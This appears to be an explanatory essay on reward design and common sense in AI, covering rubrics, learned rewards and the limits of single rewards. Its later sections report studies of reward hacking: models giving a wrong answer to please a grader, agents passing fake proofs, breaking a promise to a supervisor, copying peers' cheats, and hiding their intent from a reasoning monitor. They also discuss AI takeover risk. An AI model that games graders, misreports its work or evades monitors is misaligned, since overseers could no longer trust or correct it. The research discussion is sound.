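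Suppose someone asks whether to throw out a chipped mug that a friend left behind. A rubric might give 3 points for advising them to ask the friend, 2 for warning that a chipped rim can cut, 2 for suggesting another use for the mug, and 2 for clarity. The reply "Ask your friend first" gets 3 points for the advice and 2 for clarity, a total of 5. A thorough reply that never mentions the friend gets 2 points on each of the other three criteria, a total of 6, so training would favour it. Whoever writes the rubric could fix this by giving 5 points for advising them to ask the friend, or by giving 0 to any reply that leaves that advice out.

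Written standards are much easier to inspect than thousands of comparisons, and a developer can change one in an afternoon. However, either the rubric's author or the judge has to take the friend into account. "Respect other people's belongings" doesn't mention mugs, so a judge that applies it must already have learned that a mug left in someone's flat still belongs to the friend who left it. The judge most likely learned this piece of common sense from text, before it was used to give rewards.

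### Learning good manners from demonstrations

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, start from demonstrations instead of comparisons. They split the reward into two parts:

total reward = task reward + common-sense reward

The designer supplies the task reward, which covers the job, such as mopping the floor. The common-sense reward covers how to behave during any job, such as handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Glazer and colleagues try to learn the common-sense reward from experts by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the experts' behaviour. A network learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its actions resemble the expert's. As the agent improves, the network has to find subtler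 differences.

The test used a simulated robot arm that did jobs such as closing drawers and pressing buttons. The "common sense" was very simple. In one version, the robot's hand was supposed to move at a certain speed, and in the other, its movement commands were supposed to stay near a certain size.

When the demonstrations came from a single task, the agent copied the expert successfully. But when the researchers used the final reward to train a new agent from scratch, the new agent didn't learn the right speed, even on the same task. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Apparently the network had learned how to correct one particular agent as it improved, but not much about speed in general.

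Demonstrating one task with the target in five different places helped a little. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the right speed when the target moved somewhere new, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. The learned reward became properly reusable only when the demonstrations came from several tasks. The table shows how agents then did on a task that wasn't used to train the reward.

| Reward used to train the agent | Hand speed | Success at the task |
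|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% |
| Everything learned together, with no split | 0.11 | 67.5% |

The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. Variety probably helped for the same reason that it helped the CoinRun agent. If someone only ever carries plates slowly to the sink, an observer can't tell whether they value being careful or being near sinks. If they also carry vases and hot soup slowly, carefulness is the better explanation.

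The result is neat, but it covers only a very small part of considerate behaviour. A fixed preferred speed is about the easiest standard to carry from one task to another, whereas real care depends on context. A cushion, for example, doesn't need gentle handling. The experts were also agents trained on the true reward, so they made few of the mistakes that human demonstrators would make.

### Is one number enough?

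All these methods produce a single score. Under Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, this is not a real restriction, because people can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of one reward.

A robot cleaning a kitchen might have three options. It can leave the kitchen spotless but smash the crockery, keep the crockery safe but leave the kitchen filthy, or do a middling job of both. The last column shows a weighted sum of cleanliness and crockery safety, with weights w and 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

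| Option | Cleanliness | Crockery | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless and smashed | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Filthy and safe | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Middling | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any w, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so a weighted sum never ranks the middling option first, though most families probably would. A rule that uses the worse of each option's two scores gives the options 0, 0 and 4, so it ranks the middling option first.

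The designer could use the worse score as the reward, which would still be one number, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of single rewards. Single rewards become a problem when a goal concerns totals over time. For example, the same scores could describe how much two children, Ana and Ben, enjoy a film. Ana's favourite scores (10, 0), Ben's scores (0, 10), and a dull film that both can tolerate scores (4, 4). If the reward is the enjoyment of the less happy child each night, the robot will always show the dull film, although the children would each average 5 if they took turns. To take turns, the robot has to consider who chose last time, but a reward that depends only on tonight's film can't make Ana's film the right choice tonight and the wrong one tomorrow.

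A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their average performance on several goals. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the averages. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rules that maximise the lowest average, put one goal strictly before another, or require a minimum on one goal before pursuing the next.

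The proof requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. A reward that only has to put one chosen policy at the top is much easier to find, and one exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated world, so the reward also has to rank a mediocre policy above a terrible one.

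Caution is hard to express too. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent an aversion to risk, which is true for a single decision. Suppose a robot can take 5 points for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so a robot that maximises its average points will gamble. If the designer uses the square root of the points as the reward, the safe option earns 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so the robot chooses the safe option. This stops working over several decisions, because the sum of the square roots isn't the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the discount factors people normally use, no Markov reward can reproduce a risk-averse function of the total in every environment.

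Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive several rewards at once and keep them separate. They accept that a single reward could produce learning, imitation and even simple language, but not the full range of human social behaviour. Part of their evidence is that the brain does not weigh food against water at a fixed ratio, because the value of each depends on how hungry or thirsty the animal is. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can also depend on hunger, just as salt became attractive to the rats when they were short of it.

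Their practical argument is better. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system with separate scores for animal safety, human safety, damage and production could detect that it has never had to trade these off against each other, and then ask a person or shut down safely. Afterwards, people could see which trade-off it had made. A single total of 7 wouldn't show whether the system had given the parrot too little weight or misjudged the danger. Separate scores also make it easier to adapt when priorities change, for example when a family has a baby and quiet becomes more important than speed.

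Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals that feel hunger, thirst and pain. But they think designing separate rewards is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them.

### When a single reward is enough

A Markov reward cannot express some ordinary norms. One of Abel and colleagues' examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. Keeping to one side of a corridor is similar. Suppose a robot uses two corridors every day. It can keep left in both or right in both, but mixing the two causes collisions. Let a be the extra reward for keeping right instead of left in the first corridor, and b the extra reward for doing so in the second. For keeping left in both to earn more than either mixture, a and b must both be negative.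 But then a + b is lower than either a or b alone, so keeping right in both earns less than either mixture. No choice of a and b can therefore make both acceptable patterns earn more than the mixtures.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a fully described environment and a task, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that there isn't one. They ran it on randomly chosen tasks in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every set-up some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them, so a designer may need to know which house the robot will work in before choosing its reward.

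*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles between them. It proves that a single Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The right-hand column gives everyday examples of preferences that break each one.

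| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two outcomes can be compared, even if they come out equal | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the preference | A limit on average harm, or drawing lots to be fair |
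| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never risking a life for convenience |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can weaken preferences about what comes next, but not reverse them | Keeping promises, or taking turns |

The first four conditions are the standard ones from economics. They guarantee that some number can score each complete history. The fifth, which Bowling and colleagues add, lets that score break down into rewards for individual steps:

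score of history = reward for first event + γ × score of the rest

Here the discount factor γ can differ from one event to another, but it always stays between 0 and 1.

A limit on average harm breaks independence. Suppose a family wants as many chores done as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one thing a week on average. Careful work gets 5 chores done a week with 0.5 breakages, and hasty work gets 9 done with 2. The family prefers careful work, because hasty work exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot rests every other week, doing 1 chore and breaking nothing in those weeks. Alternating careful work with rest averages 3 chores and 0.25 breakages a week. Alternating hasty work with rest averages 5 chores and 1 breakage, which is within the limit, so the family now prefers the hasty robot.

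A preference for fairness can also violate independence. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it, but still prefer to toss a coin. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them. The parent could answer that getting a sweet after a fair toss is a different outcome from being handed one. Independence then holds, but only if the reward takes account of how the decision was made.

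Absolute prohibitions break continuity. If even the slightest risk of injuring a child outweighs any chance of a clean kitchen, then no gamble between a clean kitchen and an injured child is exactly as good as a dirty kitchen. An agent that did the right thing whatever it had to sacrifice, the extreme case of what Mao and colleagues want to measure, would break the condition in the same way. But people seldom live by such rules. Parents drive their children to swimming lessons despite the small risk. A large penalty may match what people do better than an infinite one would, as long as it isn't so large that the robot stops doing any work.

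Promises violate the last condition. You may prefer an evening at home to a dull party until you have promised to go. The promise reverses the preference, which multiplying by a γ between 0 and 1 can't do. The usual solution is to include the promise in the situation on which the reward depends. The same solution works for the corridors and the films if the robot records which side it took or who chose last. This considerably weakens the case against single rewards, though the designer has to know what to record.

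Other norms fall outside these conditions because they concern what could happen rather than what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A designer who knows the house can list the places from which a robot couldn't get back and punish it for entering them, but they need a new list for each new house. The same problem affects the sensible habit of avoiding actions that you can't undo.

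Psychologists have found that people's choices often break the standard conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals can be rational even if their behaviour isn't. That defends the hypothesis but doesn't help developers much, because reward models are trained on people's choices, and people's goals can't be observed directly. Skalse and Abate add that most algorithms for learning rewards from people assume a single Markov reward, so they will misrepresent any preferences that don't fit one.

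Chatbots avoid some of these problems because a reward model that reads a whole conversation can mark down a reply that breaks a promise made ten messages earlier. It can't, however, penalise breaches of norms that apply across conversations. Suppose a town has two equally good bakers and a thousand people ask a chatbot to recommend one. The fair approach is probably to name each baker about half the time. But a reward model that scores each conversation separately has to give both answers the same score, so a chatbot that always names the first baker gets the same reward as one that alternates.

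## When a system learns to win the reward and misses its purpose

A score that ignores fairness to bakers does limited harm. The trouble is worse when an agent discovers that it can score well without doing its job at all. Zhou and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. Any adult told to clean a room knows that hiding the mess doesn't count, although nobody says so. This makes reward gaming, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, a good test of the claim that rewards can teach common sense. (Many researchers call it reward hacking.)

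### How the score and the purpose come apart

Suppose 30 toys are lying on a living-room floor and a robot has 30 minutes to tidy up. It earns 1 point for each toy that is off the floor when an inspector looks in. The parents want the toys back in their boxes. Putting a toy in its box takes three minutes, and pushing one under the sofa takes one.

| Stage of training | Toys boxed | Toys under the sofa | Score | Gap between score and toys boxed |
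|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Skilled | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Has discovered the sofa | 7 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Later | 3 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Highest possible score | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At first the score is a perfect guide, because a robot that boxes more toys earns more points. After the robot discovers the sofa, it can hide three toys in the time it takes to box one. Each swap raises the score by 2 and lowers the number of boxed toys by 1. Training depends only on the score, so it pushes the robot all the way to the bottom row. A weaker learner might never have tried the sofa, and would then have done a better job with the same reward.

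In a well-known early case from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and kept circling to hit them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

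### Not knowing, and knowing but chasing the score

The boat agent had only images and points, so it didn't know what a race was and couldn't have known what its designers meant. By contrast, a seven-year-old who shoves toys under the bed and announces that the room is clean knows what "clean" means and where a parent is likely to look. The child has the common sense that the boat agent lacks, but is missing a behavioural value, or at least a strong enough one. You can't tell just from seeing an agent game its reward whether it lacks common sense or such a value.

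Stating the purpose plainly is one way to test whether an agent misunderstood it or understood it and pursued the reward anyway. The statement should help in the first case but may do very little in the second.

Some language models fail in the second way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint, or saved copy, from late in the reward training of OpenAI's o3. Someone asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data beside the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It very likely knew what "odd" meant. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

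Another case from 2026 is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that made unproved conjectures pass as proved. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fake ones. The technology site tbreak reports that after 37 genuine solutions, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. A proof checker is about the most reliable source of reward there is, yet a flaw in the software around it still let fake proofs through.

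The agent that found the flaw recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough worth preserving. It may have seen nothing wrong or may not have cared. But about 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning the others or filing complaints, so plenty of them could tell that the fakes weren't what anyone had wanted.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed models' beliefs about the grader.

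They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one of two interchangeable ways of writing a piece of code and users prefer the other. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and users don't − how often it uses the style when users like it and the grader doesn't

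A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The second copy is necessary because training on a lot of text about a coding style might make any model use that style more. The researchers taught the beliefs through training because a model might treat an odd claim in its prompt as false or as a sign of a test.

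They applied this to several checkpoints from a run of o3's reward training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The gap stayed fairly flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

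The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
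|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task also stated that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. After reading them, the late checkpoint usually broke the promise anyway, and its written reasoning often made clear why, so it resembles the child with the toys more than the boat. The 87% was close to the rate before the model read any of the documents, so it had probably assumed all along that finishing the task was what counted.

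The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 changed much less, but its makers also thought it had picked up cheating less strongly.

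These results come from unfinished models without safety training, and the size of the trend varied across sets of tasks. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent generally, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after reading them than before. The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, but it didn't appear. Olmo's reward training was presumably much smaller than o3's, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

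### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also see when other agents cheat and go unpunished. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was to write code that fooled it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

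Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule, but 33% of agents in teams broke it in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to one line telling teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 single agents given that line, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

Once the team's shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The habit carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they hadn't. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

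Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not always spread in these networks.

Many of the agents wrote that they were copying the cheat because the team had accepted it before, so they may not have been just chasing the score, even though they had the rule in front of them. A new employee who sees everyone ignore a written rule, and sees the manager approve the results, may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies. If the agents reasoned this way, they misjudged what was wanted, which is a failure to read context. Some agents also may not have thought of a way to pass until they saw the cheat. Showing single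 agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

The agents' reactions to extra information suggest a mixture. Each row below compares agents that had seen a cheat with agents that had seen the same cheat and the extra information.

| Extra information | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| An audit has reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
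| The test is faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The test is faulty (gpt-5.6-terra) | 61% | 32% |
| The test is faulty (gpt-5.6-luna) | 95% | 81% |
| One honest colleague's warning | 76% | 15% |
| Two honest warnings | 76% | 3% |

The last two rows suggest that a lot of the cheating came from a mistaken idea of what was acceptable, because a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule should have made little difference if the agents were only trying to pass. But the team hadn't accepted the cheat in those rows. In a separate experiment where it had, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

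Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Like the other models, it learned from text and rewards, so that combination does not make cheating unavoidable.

Vaid's 17 experiments cover 20,111 agents, although the total seems to count some of them once per round. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Outside the laboratory, agents that come across a cheat may already be looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat.

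### Why more varied training could make it worse

Moving the coin around in training helped the CoinRun agent learn to look for it. Developers now train language models on a wide range of tasks, spanning about a million environments according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). One might hope that this much variety would force a model to understand what people want.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reward training, and the team tested it on several kinds of such training. For a fixed amount of computing, the framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

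*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the basic mechanism as selection. A pattern of thought spreads if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and it starts with an advantage if the model was already inclined to think that way.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a model gets 1,000 attempts at a trick that works in only one of them. With 10,000 environments, it gets one attempt, which is hardly enough to learn the trick. But a habit of working out what the grader will check could be useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. Variety makes the tricks that compete with this habit harder to learn, without making the habit itself more rewarding.

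*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the minimum needed follows a roughly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The model is highly simplified, however, and it assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage.

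Asking "what does this person actually need?" is also useful in nearly every environment, so variety should favour that habit too. The hope for general understanding therefore still holds, but that understanding is just as useful for working out what a grader will reward. In CoinRun, the reward always came from the coin, so running to the right stopped working when the coin was moved. A model that pursues the grader's approval can't fail this way, because the grader gives the reward. It earns as much as a model that pursues the purpose when the grader and the purpose agree, and more when they disagree.

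More variety can therefore stop a model from pursuing the wrong feature of the world, but probably not from pursuing the reward itself. The prediction is only about the direction in which training pushes a model, and the Olmo result suggests that the push can be too weak to notice.

### Better graders, consequences and users

The obvious remedy is a better grader. Suppose the inspector looks under the sofa one day in ten and deducts 10 points for every toy there. A hidden toy then earns 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 points on average, while a boxed toy still earns 1 point for three minutes' work. Boxing earns more per minute as long as the inspector checks more than one day in fifteen. But this only discourages hiding toys under the sofa, and somebody had to think of checking there.

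The grader could also judge how an agent got its result. One comment in *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests rewarding a good outcome only if principled reasoning led to it. This could work if the grader judges the reasoning correctly, but it can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor of the model's written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

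A good grader may not stop cheating from spreading, either. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated, even though the one they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. But these agents weren't learning from rewards. If they had been, the rejections would have lowered their reward, and they might well have learned to stop.

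Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards would catch the hidden toys in the same way as the binned plates, once the parents went looking for them. This seems the most promising reply for everyday common sense, since people quickly notice missing toys and plates. But it is a proposal, with no measurement of how much gaming it would prevent. User feedback also has a weakness, as Vaid cites earlier research showing that models trained to produce work people prefer tend to agree with whatever the user thinks.

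One training method has had a large measured effect on the consequences of gaming, though not on gaming itself. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on its programming tests went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom later reproduced part of this result at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

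The Anthropic team then told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the team's explanation that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat led to the other conduct too, and permission to cheat broke that association.

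If that is right, the remedy works because the model has enough common sense about cheating to distinguish breaking a rule from doing something it was told was fine. The same page also contains the objection that if the fix depends on a prompt, "we have no fix". That seems too harsh for a change with such a large effect, but a developer who uses it still has a model that cheats. Højmark and colleagues also note that models trained this way can still carry over unwanted behaviour.

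### How much danger is there?

Paul Christiano helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

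The o3 results support the second half of that concern, but they don't come close to showing a takeover. Returning 4 when asked for an odd number serves a very limited goal and is far from seizing control of anything. The route Christiano fears would require much more capable models that pursue high scores strongly enough to protect those scores from the people who set them.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that this kind of motive could be manageable. An AI that wants high reward may be easy to satisfy, so developers could give it the reward as long as they don't catch it acting dangerously. The AI would then gain less by taking power from them. In the living room example, this would mean promising the robot its 30 points wherever the toys end up.

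The robot would no longer have a reason to use the sofa, but it would also have no reason to tidy up unless it cared about something besides points. Redwood accepts this, and expects the method to make an AI more helpful only to the extent that the AI already has good motives that reward-seeking interferes with. The plan also depends on what the AI wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that a wish for high reward on the current task is only one of several similar motives that training might produce, and that these motives carry different risks. A guaranteed score won't satisfy an AI that seeks approval now to gain influence later.
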